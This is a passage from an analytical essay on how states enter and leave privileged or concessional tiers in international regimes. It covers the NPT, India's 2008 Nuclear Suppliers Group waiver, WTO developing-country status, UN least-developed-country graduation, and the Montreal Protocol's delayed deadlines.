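The 1995 conference strengthened the procedure for future reviews but could not agree on a review of the treaty's previous five years. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as part of 13 practical steps. The 2005 conference failed, but in 2010 the parties agreed on 22 disarmament actions (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). Since then they have agreed on nothing of substance. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

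The NPT review conference failed for the third consecutive time on 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not submit the text for adoption.

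The draft text already contained little on disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about each other's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments from it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the language dropped between the first draft and the last, including the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. China's delegate had made much the same point at the 1995 conference, saying that nobody should read the extension as making the five states' prerogative permanent.

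The failure moved no state to another tier, and success would not have either, because placement is not open to review. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the parties' legal obligations remain. The parties will meet again in 2031.

Deadlock favors the five nuclear-weapon states, which keep their status without anyone's agreement. The other parties want dates, reports and negotiations, and under consensus they can get them only if the five consent. The 2026 draft would have scheduled discussions of the five's national reports at the next review conference, but that modest gain was lost when the draft failed.

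Sources disagree about how much it matters when a review conference ends without an agreed document. BASIC's *The False Binary* (2026) describes the relationship between consensus and progress as uneven, which is fair, since the five nuclear-weapon states have not done much of what they agreed to in 2000 and 2010. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, replies that treaties depend on their members' continued acceptance and investment, and that it is "self-soothing" to suppose otherwise. Elbahtimy is probably right that failed reviews weaken the treaty, but the damage is hard to measure, and no state has yet left over one.

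### Two ways round the cutoff

Many non-nuclear states have responded by writing a treaty with no tiers. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, negotiated at the UN in 2017, bans the weapons for every party. It has 101 signatories and parties, according to a message from the campaign group ICAN in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a consensus declaration and nine decisions. Consensus was easier to reach because the nuclear-armed states were absent, but the parties still put off setting up a trust fund for victims of nuclear weapons.

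Like the students shut out of the upper group in Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam's experiment, these states acted together, but they used ordinary UN diplomacy. They have challenged the legitimacy of the top tier while staying in the NPT and continuing to meet their own duties. No nuclear-armed state has joined them so far, and neither have most of the allies that rely on American nuclear protection.

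India found another way around the closed top tier. It could not join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state because of the 1967 cutoff, and joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state would have meant giving up its arsenal. Staying out left it without access to civil nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, normally required a buyer outside the top tier to place all of its nuclear activities under IAEA inspection, a condition the 1995 principles had also endorsed.

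The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) confirms that the group exempted India from this rule on 6 September 2008, by consensus and on an American proposal. Members could now supply India's inspected civil programme, although its military programme remained closed to inspectors. In the adopted text, India undertook to follow the group's export guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and work towards a ban on producing material for weapons. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) points out that the waiver did not directly mention what would happen if India tested again.

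Prime Minister Manmohan Singh welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008). India's status under the NPT had not changed, but it had gained the civil trade that non-nuclear-weapon states got for renouncing the bomb, without giving up its own. The United States later also moved India to a more favoured group under its own export rules.

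Critics thought the waiver unfair to states that had kept the bargain. The peace organisation WILPF also condemned the pressure that Washington had put on six governments that opposed it. The fairness objection is strong, and any regime that copied the method would face a further problem, because the waiver applied only to India and set no criteria that Pakistan or Israel could try to meet. India's commitments may have been worth having, but the conditions were negotiated for a state that a great power wanted as a partner. A closed tier does not prevent such exceptions and may encourage them, since a state that is too important to leave out has no regular way in.

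### Has the closed tier worked?

Compliance has been good. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan, the other three nuclear-armed states outside the top tier, never joined. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared.

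Some states outside the top tier still object to the arrangement. Tanzania, one of the four states that voted against the treaty in 1968, told the 1995 conference that continuing it unchanged would "perpetuate the inequalities", according to the United Nations' *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995). After the 2026 failure, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, South Africa and two other states complained that the five nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility. They have grounds for complaint, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and Kimball argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament obligation. Arsenals have shrunk since 1995, when the five had about 41,000 warheads by the Malaysian delegate's figures, and the world total is now around 12,000. But most of that reduction came from dealings between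 Washington and Moscow, and it has largely stopped.

Many of the states that complain about the Non-Proliferation Treaty but comply with it might have done without nuclear weapons anyway, so their compliance is weak evidence that a closed tier can last for decades. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics on many countries with a case study of South Korea and found that a protector's guarantee significantly reduces a state's inclination to seek the bomb. Germany and Japan have both the treaty and American protection, so their restraint doesn't show which matters more. Cost, technical difficulty and pressure from the superpowers also held states back.

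Selection makes the treaty's effect even harder to measure. Onderco reports that states facing more severe threats were less likely to sign. Suppose that 95 states with no interest in the bomb joined a treaty and five that wanted it stayed out. Membership would then predict restraint perfectly, even if the treaty had no effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* found mixed results across 13 quantitative studies and asks whether the effect can be determined from the data at all.

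Even a reliable estimate of the treaty's effect would not isolate the effect of closing the top tier, because there is no similar treaty with an open top tier to compare it with. India is the closest case for judging whether better access improves an excluded state's conduct. It has not tested a nuclear weapon since the waiver, but it had already stopped testing ten years earlier.

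## Do countries give up developing-country status at the World Trade Organization?

Nobody can force a World Trade Organization member to give up developing-country status. Brazil, South Korea and China have promised not to claim some of its benefits, but all three have kept the status. Countries do leave the smaller category of least developed countries, because the United Nations assesses them and sets a date for them to leave. Three were due to leave in November 2026, but only Laos did.

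### A status that members choose

WTO agreements give developing countries "special and differential treatment". They get more time to carry out agreements, smaller commitments in negotiations and help building administrative capacity, as Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*. For example, they may keep safeguards, which are temporary restrictions against a surge of imports, for two years longer than other members can. Other members' safeguards also generally do not apply to them, according to *Developing Country Status Up for Debate at WTO*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye that describes both rules.

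No WTO agreement defines a developing country. Members declare their own status, although others can challenge a decision to use a particular benefit, according to the WTO's website. About two-thirds of the 164 members called themselves developing when the Asia Society published *China's Developing Country Status in the WTO*. South Korea and Kenya are therefore in the same tier. Some benefits, such as transition periods, expire, but the status itself has no test, end date or review.

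### Where the rules do contain a test

The WTO's subsidies agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting, but its Annex VII exempts the least developed countries and about twenty other named countries, including India. A named country loses the exemption when its income per person has been at least $1,000, in 1990 dollars, for three years in a row. It gets the exemption back if its income falls below that level again.

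By 2017, WTO figures showed that India no longer met the income test for its exemption on export subsidies. Although the income limit applied automatically, India kept the subsidies and argued that it now had eight years to phase them out. The United States filed a complaint, and in October 2019 a WTO panel ruled that the exemption had ended and India was not entitled to the eight years. India appealed just before the WTO's appeals court stopped working, and the two governments settled the case in 2023 along with several others.

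Importing countries also set eligibility tests for their tariff-preference schemes, under which they charge poorer countries lower duties. These schemes are voluntary, so the importer can withdraw a preference without the exporter's consent. The European Union's ordinary scheme has dropped countries after the World Bank classed them as upper-middle income for three years in a row. Its most generous scheme, Everything But Arms, gives the least developed countries duty-free access without quotas.

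Under some schemes, a country can lose trade preferences on a product while staying in the scheme. *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy LightCastle Partners, describes what Bangladesh would face under GSP+, the EU scheme it hopes to use next. GSP+ covers 66% of tariff lines and requires more of a product's value to come from the exporting country. Bangladesh could also lose the preference on products for which it supplied more than 6% of total EU imports or 37% of imports under the scheme, and clothing would probably be one of them.

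The UN's list of least developed countries has the most elaborate test. The Committee for Development Policy, an independent advisory body, reviews the list every three years. It looks at income per person, an index of health and education, and an index of economic and environmental vulnerability, on which a lower score is better. A country qualifies to leave by meeting two of the three thresholds at two consecutive reviews. UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, describes a second route, under which income alone is enough if it is at least three times the threshold.

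A country must do better to leave the UN's list of least developed countries than to stay off it. According to the UN, a country joins only if its income is $1,088 or less, its human assets score is 60 or less and its vulnerability score is 36 or more. At the 2024 review, the thresholds for leaving were an income of $1,306 or more, a human assets score of 66 or more and a vulnerability score of 32 or less. The gap stops a country near the thresholds from moving on and off the list with each change in its statistics. Requiring a country to qualify for leaving at two reviews also helps prevent this. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *The 2024 triennial review of the list of least developed countries* (2024) records that Zambia met enough of the thresholds in 2021 but not in 2024, after its income had fallen.

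Bangladesh shows how the test works. By May 2026 the committee was using an income threshold of $1,346, according to LightCastle Partners.

| Measure | Bangladesh, May 2026 | Threshold for leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $2,921 | $1,346 or more | Met |
| Human assets index | 79.4 | 66 or more | Met |
| Vulnerability index | 23.7 | 32 or less | Met |

Bangladesh's income is below the $4,038 needed to graduate on income alone, but it qualifies under the three tests. It would stop qualifying only if it failed two of them at once, for example if its income fell by 54% and its vulnerability score rose by 35%. Nepal has a smaller margin because it passed only two tests at the 2024 review. Its income was $1,300, six dollars below the threshold.

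The committee also uses judgement. Myanmar met all three thresholds in 2024, but the committee put off a decision because the figures did not yet reflect the damage done by the 2021 military takeover.

### Why Laos left and Bangladesh and Nepal stayed

Laos met two of the thresholds in 2018 and all three in 2021, according to *Statement by Ms. Rabab Fatima at the Policy Roundtable*. It then had five years to prepare and left the category on 24 November 2026. It was the ninth country to leave since the UN created the category in 1971, and 43 countries remain in it, according to the WTO (2026).

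Bangladesh has been on the list of least developed countries since 1975. It was first due to leave in 2024, but the pandemic delayed this to 24 November 2026. A new government took office on 17 February 2026 and asked the next day for three more years. Nepal made the same request in May. The General Assembly granted both requests on 29 October, moving the date to 24 November 2029. No country objected, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). France, Canada and the European Union spoke in favour, while urging Bangladesh to continue its reforms.

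The scores do not explain which countries left. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Enhanced monitoring of countries that are graduating or have graduated* (2025) gives figures for all three countries from the year before.

| Country | Income per person | Human assets | Vulnerability | What happened in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $2,899 | 77.8 | 22.1 | Stayed, new date in 2029 |
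| Laos | $2,375 | 75.3 | 30.6 | Left |
| Nepal | $1,404 | 77.6 | 29.0 | Stayed, new date in 2029 |

Laos was weaker than Bangladesh on every measure, and it also had high inflation, a falling currency and mounting debt. But the committee normally recommends an extension only if a government asks for one in writing, and the committee has to find that outside shocks have seriously disrupted the country's preparations or put its eligibility at risk.

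Bangladesh named nine shocks. The committee had considered four of them in 2024, including the after-effects of the pandemic, and decided that they did not justify more time. The other five were new or had worsened, especially the war in Iran, which threatened the country's gas supply. The committee recommended the full three years despite the assessment's conclusion, reported in The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026), that "a shorter extension" would probably serve Bangladesh better because delay would also postpone the benefits of depending less on trade preferences.

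Trade was the main reason for wanting to stay on the list of least developed countries. Bangladesh projected that leaving would reduce its exports by $17.5 billion a year, according to the Atlantic Council. LightCastle Partners cites UN modelling in which exports fall by 28% if Bangladesh moves from Everything But Arms to the EU's standard preferences. These losses would not have begun in 2026, since the EU continues duty-free access for three years after a country leaves the list.

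Some of the warnings look inflated, and a government that wants to keep a concession has good reason to quote high estimates. Nepali officials said that losing preferences could affect up to 35% of employment in productive sectors, according to IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026). An earlier study by the International Trade Centre, summarised on the UN's *Nepal graduation status* page, estimated that tariff changes would reduce Nepal's exports by 4.3%. A loss of that size seems unlikely to put a third of those jobs at risk, although jobs and exports are different measures and some industries would suffer far more than others.

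### The default changes once there is a date

After the committee recommends that a country leave the category, the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of 54 states, must endorse the recommendation before the General Assembly can act on it. If the council does nothing, the country stays. The committee recommended Tuvalu in 2012 and Kiribati in 2018, and the council has repeatedly put off a decision on both. Tuvalu's income was more than five times the threshold in 2024, but it is among the states most exposed to climate change. The committee accepts that Tuvalu needs help but would rather provide that help outside the category. It has warned that keeping such countries in the category damages the category's credibility.

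Once the General Assembly has set a date, the country leaves on that day unless the Assembly passes another resolution, so Bangladesh and Nepal had to get other governments to act. They did so easily because an extension keeps existing trade terms, which gives few states a reason to object. A date therefore puts more pressure on a government than a recommendation does, but the other members can still postpone it if they want to.

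The new date may not be firm either. The committee has said it will not support another extension for Bangladesh, but LightCastle Partners points out that this is a statement about the committee's future advice, not a binding rule. Bangladesh is supposed to use the three years to repair its banks and raise more tax, but neither reform is a condition for leaving. It will leave in 2029 if it still meets the thresholds, even if it has done neither. It can also ask for another extension if it has another crisis.

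### The American criteria of 2019

The United States wanted the WTO to have a test for developing-country status too. In January 2019 it circulated *Self Declared Development Status Risks Institutional Irrelevance*, which argued that developing countries no longer had enough in common to share one status. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of people in extreme poverty fell only from 59% to 41% between 1993 and 2015, and their number rose by 26%, while other developing economies advanced much further. A single status for all these countries does little to direct help to the poorest.

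The United States' *Procedures to Strengthen the Negotiating Function of the WTO* (2019), a draft decision, proposed four criteria. A member would get no special treatment in current or future negotiations if it

- belonged to the OECD or had begun the process of joining,
- belonged to the G20 group of large economies,
- counted as a high-income country at the World Bank, or
- accounted for at least 0.5% of world merchandise trade.

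Meeting any one of these was enough. South Korea met all four.

China, India, South Africa and several other members replied that the gap in living standards between developed and developing countries was still wide, and that special treatment was a right under the WTO treaties, part of what developing countries had received in return for accepting the rest of the rules. They also defended each member's right to decide its own status.

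Much of this disagreement is about what a concession is for. If it is for countries that need it, income per person is the obvious test, and the G20 and trade-share criteria are hard to defend. India's income per person is close to that of Bangladesh, which the UN still counts among the least developed countries, yet India would have lost special treatment because its economy is large. If the aim is to limit the burden on other members, size matters, because an exemption for India affects world markets far more than one for Nepal. The American proposal combined the two aims without a way to weigh them, which made it easy for India to reject. It also offered little to the countries that would lose special treatment. The WTO normally decides by consensus, so any of them could block the proposal, and the General Council never adopted it.

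It was also unclear how much self-declared developing-country status had held the WTO back. In *Statement As Delivered by Ambassador Dennis Shea*, which introduced the proposal, Shea (2020) called the causes of the organisation's paralysis "complex and varied" and began his list with the conduct of the appeals court and members' lack of transparency.

### What Brazil, South Korea and China gave up

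The United States had more success with individual governments.

| Country | What it gave up | What it kept | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, March 2019 | Special treatment in WTO negotiations, starting from then | Developing-country status and benefits under existing agreements | The United States backed its bid to join the OECD |
| South Korea, October 2019 | Special treatment in future negotiations | Developing-country status and its existing farm protection | An American deadline for reform had just passed |
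| China, September 2025 | New special treatment in current and future negotiations | Developing-country status, existing commitments and transition periods | Western criticism and pressure for WTO reform |

Brazil's exchange was the most open, with Presidents Jair Bolsonaro and Donald Trump announcing both sides of it in the same joint statement. South Korea acted under a threat. In July 2019 Trump had said that if the WTO didn't make progress on the issue within 90 days, the United States would stop treating countries as developing if it considered them too advanced. South Korea announced its decision just after the deadline. It had used its status mainly to protect farmers, and it kept a tariff of more than 500% on imported rice, according to Drishti IAS's *Developing Country Status in WTO* (2019).

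China's premier, Li Qiang, announced its decision at the United Nations. Lenk thinks that Beijing wanted to ease criticism from the EU and the United States, and that it kept the status partly to reassure other developing countries, many of which see it as an ally. The sacrifice was limited because China had joined the WTO in 2001 on much stricter terms than most developing countries. Analysts also disagree about how much its claims to special treatment had affected negotiations.

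All three promises apply to future agreements. WTO negotiations are slow and often fail, so a claim to lighter obligations under a future agreement is not worth much. None of the three governments gave up a benefit it was already receiving, whereas Bangladesh and Nepal faced that loss. The three promises are evidence that pressure and side deals can get a government to make a small concession when it loses little by doing so.

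### The dispute at Yaoundé

The American position had hardened by the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, cited anonymous participants who said the United States now seemed to want the same rules for every member, with targeted help where a country needed it. The United States blamed self-designation for the WTO's problems in general, a much stronger claim than Shea's. Kanth was writing for the Third World Network, which is sympathetic to developing countries, so Washington might have summarized its case differently.

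The EU also wanted more targeted help, based on what each member could manage. Its *EU Submission on WTO Reform*, written before the conference, had argued that the WTO's founders never meant the balance of concessions to stay fixed. India answered that special treatment was a treaty commitment and would be needed until inequality between members ended. Gambia was open to reform but did not accept the EU's proposal.

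Six months after promising to give up future benefits, China still opposed a test of eligibility for special and differential treatment (SDT). It said that outside criteria were "never going to make SDT more effective". A country that has voluntarily given up future benefits would lose little more by accepting criteria, but it would lose the credit for having volunteered and might anger its allies.

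The conference did not resolve the dispute, and members still choose their own status. According to LightCastle Partners, ministers also failed to agree on extending several flexibilities on subsidies, intellectual property and agriculture for the least developed countries. The deadlock affected these countries even though they had already passed a test of need.

### Making it easier to leave

Governments seldom leave a concessional tier without outside pressure. That pressure has come from a bargain with a powerful trading partner, as with Brazil, or from a threshold that someone else applies, as with Laos. A threshold is fairer because it treats similar countries alike, but it is hard to introduce once countries have the benefit, at least where they can veto the change. The subsidies agreement avoided this problem by including its income threshold from the start, and the UN avoids it because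 it can remove a country from its list of least developed countries without that country's consent.

Notice and gradual withdrawal seem to help. The committee has found that countries need about five years to prepare, not the standard three, and it says in *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category* (2025) that it will normally recommend the longer period. In 2024 Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal asked for five years, and the committee praised their commitment to leaving the category. A year later Cambodia and Senegal were preparing to leave, but the committee listed Djibouti among the countries with deferred recommendations. Agreeing to a distant date is easy, so Cambodia and Senegal's commitment won't be tested until 2029, when they are due to leave.

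WTO members have also made it easier to leave the UN's list of least developed countries. One decision encourages countries that grant trade preferences to withdraw them gradually. Another gives countries that leave the list three years to adjust to WTO rules, during which they can still get the technical help reserved for the least developed. Bangladesh would have had all this on leaving in 2026, plus three more years of duty-free access to the EU, but it still asked to stay on the list. A transition reduces the burden of leaving, but a government can often reduce it further by postponing its exit, and it still gets the transition when it leaves.

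The committee has proposed a fixed nine-year transition after a country leaves, with a procedure for readmitting it if it falls back below the thresholds. Readmission would remove one good reason for delay, the fear that a country might leave just before a disaster and be unable to return. It would help Bangladesh less, because its exporters fear losing trade preferences even if the country keeps growing.

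At Yaoundé, China recommended a different model, the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures. Each developing country sorts the agreement's obligations into those it can meet at once, those it needs more time for, and those it needs both time and help for, then sets its own dates. The country keeps its status, but each delay ends separately, and nobody has to decide whether the country as a whole is still developing. This works well for customs reform, which most governments want anyway, but a government protecting its rice farmers would probably choose a very distant date.

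## Can lighter duties be given an end date, as in the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set later deadlines for developing countries instead of letting each country choose its own. They had until 2010 to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. The deadlines apply to particular chemicals, not to the developing-country tier, which still has 147 members. A country could therefore lose a concession on schedule without anyone having to decide that it was no longer developing.

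### Who qualified, and for how long

The concession is in Article 5 of the treaty, and officials call the countries that use it Article 5 parties. *Article 5*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's administrative office, limits the concession to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main CFCs and halons (gases for fighting fires), either when they joined or at some point before 1999. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports.

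A qualifying country could delay each control by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs", but its consumption could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person during the delay. Its later limits were percentages of a baseline, which was the lower of its average consumption in 1995–97 and 0.3 kilograms per person.

For example, a country of 10 million people that consumed 2,400 tonnes of CFCs a year in 1995–97 was using 0.24 kilograms per person, which was below the cap of 0.3 kilograms, so its baseline was 2,400 tonnes. It could use that much a year from mid-1999, 1,200 tonnes from 2005, 360 tonnes from 2007 and nothing from 2010. If it had consumed 3,500 tonnes a year, the cap would have limited its baseline to 3,000. The method was flawed because a country below the cap could get a bigger allowance by using more CFCs in 1995–97.

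The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* gives the CFC schedules for both tiers.

| Step | Developed countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50% cut | No such step | January 2005 |
| 75% cut | January 1994 | No such step |
| 85% cut | No such step | January 2007 |
| 100% cut, with possible exemptions for essential uses | January 1996 | January 2010 |

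Developing countries' CFC freeze came ten years after developed countries', but their final phase-out date came 14 years after. In 1990 the parties agreed that developed countries would phase out CFCs by 2000, and Article 5 ties the ten-year delay to that schedule. Developed countries then moved their date up to 1996, while developing countries kept 2010. At the 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, argued that a country like India could not go any faster, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*.

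Developing countries later accepted an earlier date for phasing out HCFCs, the milder chemicals that first replaced many CFCs. They originally had until 2040, according to SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*. In 2007 the parties adopted *Decision XIX/6*, which requires developing (Article 5) countries to reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment. Such a change can pass by a two-thirds vote if it also has majorities among both the developing and the developed countries voting, so neither tier can move the dates alone. Bangladesh, by contrast, got its exit from the least developed countries postponed with no objections.

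### Why the dates were believable

Rich countries committed to financing the Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990 to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. If a refrigerator factory has to replace machinery to stop using CFCs, the fund can pay for the conversion, but not for a general expansion of the plant.

Article 5 also gives developing countries a remedy if the money does not arrive. It recognizes that their ability to comply will depend on finance and technology from developed countries. A country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that inadequate help has left it unable to meet a limit. The parties must then consider its case, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it while they do so. This protection was useful because the donors were not always reliable. Down To Earth reported that France, Britain,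 Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their payments in 1992 and unwilling to pledge more.

Staying outside the treaty was unattractive too, because members restricted trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals. The original text, reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), allowed imports from a non-member if the parties found that it fully complied with the ordinary controls. Those controls had no ten-year delay, so a developing country could get the later dates only by joining.

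The Montreal Protocol is fairly lenient with countries that miss a limit. A committee of ten parties examines the data that countries report, and a country in breach normally submits an action plan with dated targets for returning to compliance. It can keep receiving help in the meantime. The parties can also restrict its trade in the chemicals concerned, but they rely mainly on the plans.

### Phase-out and a breach

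The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that Article 5 countries have completely phased out CFCs, halons and three other ozone-depleting chemicals. It counts 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption eliminated since 1991, weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone. The fund is reporting on its own work here. The Ozone Secretariat puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%.

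Reported figures can miss illegal production. In 2018 scientists announced that air measurements showed emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, had been rising since about 2012. Every country's deadline to stop producing it had passed by 2010, and national reports had not revealed the breach. Later measurements traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown.

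Monitoring remains patchy. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed adding stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them. They are still trying to explain why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than reported emissions would produce. However, the Multilateral Fund has decided to pilot monitoring projects, according to its *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

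### New chemicals, new delays

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the older gases in cooling equipment. They do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate, and the parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them. The Kigali Amendment gave developing countries new delays and split them into two groups. Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states, while most other developing countries, including China, are in Group 1.

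| | Most developed countries | Article 5, Group 1 | Article 5, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for the HFC baseline | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Controls begin | 2019, with a cut | 2024, with a freeze | 2028, with a freeze |
| First cut for Article 5 countries | – | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final cut | 85% by 2036 | 80% by 2045 | 85% by 2047 |

The later baseline years may help Group 2 as much as the later deadlines do. HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year worldwide in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). If a country's use grows by 10% a year, setting the baseline four years later makes the HFC part of it 46% larger. The whole allowance would rise by less, because part of the baseline comes from past HCFC use. The tiers also don't reach the same end point this time, since no country has to reach zero and Group 1 can keep 20% of its baseline.

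Very hot countries can also claim an exemption for certain air-conditioning equipment. To qualify, a country must have at least two months a year, on a 30-year average, in which peak temperatures average above 35°C. The test is based on temperature, so it treats a rich Gulf state and a poor Sahel country alike if their summers are equally hot.

By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat says almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The campaign group EIA (2025) found 14 of 122 countries above their baselines. Some of its data were from 2023, before the first freeze for developing countries began, so some of the 14 may not have been in breach.

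Money may be a bigger problem. The protocol's technical panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29, allAfrica reported during the Kigali talks. The parties agreed on $695 million, 41–57% of the estimate, and nearly half of that sum was unspent money from earlier years. The secretariat called the package adequate. If it proves too small, countries that miss their HFC limits can cite Article 5 in their defence.

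### Why Singapore and Qatar are still Article 5 countries

The protocol does not define a developing country, and income was never a formal test for that status. The parties agreed on a list of developing countries in 1989, and in 1992 they decided to consider each application to join it separately rather than adopt criteria (Ozone Secretariat, *Proposal by South Africa to be classified as a Party*, 1997).

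In 1993 the parties kept Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates out of Article 5 because they used more than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/4*, the parties promised to revise these countries' classification if new data justified it. All six later got in, and only Cyprus has left. A country could thus enter the concessional tier by reducing its consumption. But in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, the parties allowed late entrants only the remainder of the ten-year delay. They also exempted these countries from paying into the fund but urged them not to draw on it.

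South Africa moved from the developed to the developing tier in 1997. Its Ministry of Environmental Affairs and Tourism explained in *Reclassification of SA to "Developing Country Status"* (1997) that the original classification had ignored most South Africans. The move would save the country about 3 million rand a year in contributions and give farmers five more years to replace a pesticide. In return, South Africa promised not to go back to chemicals it had already given up or seek money for duties it had accepted as a developed country. It became eligible for help with its new HCFC duties in 2007.

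Departures have been rarer. The Ozone Secretariat's *Definitions and classification* lists requests to leave from only five countries: Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia. All five asked around the time they joined the European Union, whose own ozone rules would have left them little benefit from later deadlines. A wealthy country outside the EU has no such reason to leave. It would face earlier deadlines and have to pay into the fund, and no income threshold would force it out.

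In 2022 the US Senate voted 96–0 that China was not a developing country, and in 2023 the United States proposed reclassifying it under the protocol. China called this an attempt to politicise the protocol, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023). Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said that countries should nominate themselves, as they always had. Australia and Canada argued on procedural grounds that the proposal should be discussed. Bahrain said that past decisions had all rested on consumption. That was only partly true, since the parties had accepted Turkey and Georgia as developing countries because bodies such as the World Bank and the OECD classed them that way. The consumption threshold also no longer helps distinguish countries, because it counts chemicals that developing countries have now given up. China is still classed as a developing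 country under Article 5.

### The climate convention's fixed lists

Countries are also hard to reclassify under the 1992 climate convention, which has no timetable for ending lighter duties without reclassification. Its Annex I names the industrialised countries with the main duties to limit emissions, and Annex II names those that must also provide finance. The lists have no end date, and the convention sets no income or emissions level at which a country joins them. It scheduled one review of the lists, to be completed by the end of 1998, and required the consent of any country whose listing would change.

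In 1997, the UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention* replaced Czechoslovakia with its two successor states and added a few other countries that had agreed, including Croatia, Liechtenstein and Monaco. South Korea, Singapore and China were not added. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted at the same meeting, set emission limits only for countries with Annex I duties, and those limits did not extend to other countries after ten years.

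The Paris Agreement of 2015 largely avoided relying on the lists by asking every country to set its own target. A draft from the November climate talks, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), still referred to countries' "differentiated responsibilities" but tied them to national circumstances. These responsibilities can therefore change as countries grow richer, but each government judges how much its own circumstances have changed.

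### Time, money or cheap substitutes?

The deadline was probably not enough by itself. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an institute that campaigns on climate policy, attributes the protocol's success "in large part" to the fund. IGSD was arguing for more funding at the time, but the treaty itself links finance to compliance. WTO transition periods also have end dates, but usually no fund to help pay for meeting the duties that follow.

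South Africa began on the faster schedule and had to pay into the fund instead of receiving help from it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/27*, it had met all its obligations by 1997, with an income of about $3,160 per person. One middle-income country therefore managed without the money or the delay, but much poorer countries, with fewer engineers and less capital, might not have.

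Substitutes for CFCs also mattered, and the delay made them easier to get. Manufacturers in developed countries had to abandon CFCs by 1996, so factories in Article 5 countries then had 14 years to buy equipment that others had already tested. Bangladesh lacks this large advantage, since waiting does not reduce the cost of losing a tariff preference. Fossil fuels are also much harder to replace than refrigerants, so the climate convention might have struggled even with a timetable.

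Still, some producers in the CFC-11 episode evidently preferred the old gas, which suggests that substitutes were not cheap enough to make the ban unnecessary. Their production might have been legal under an open-ended concession. Because the concession ended in 2010, it was a breach that China had to stop, even though China was still in the developing tier.

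## Do the OECD and the European Union promote states that meet their criteria?

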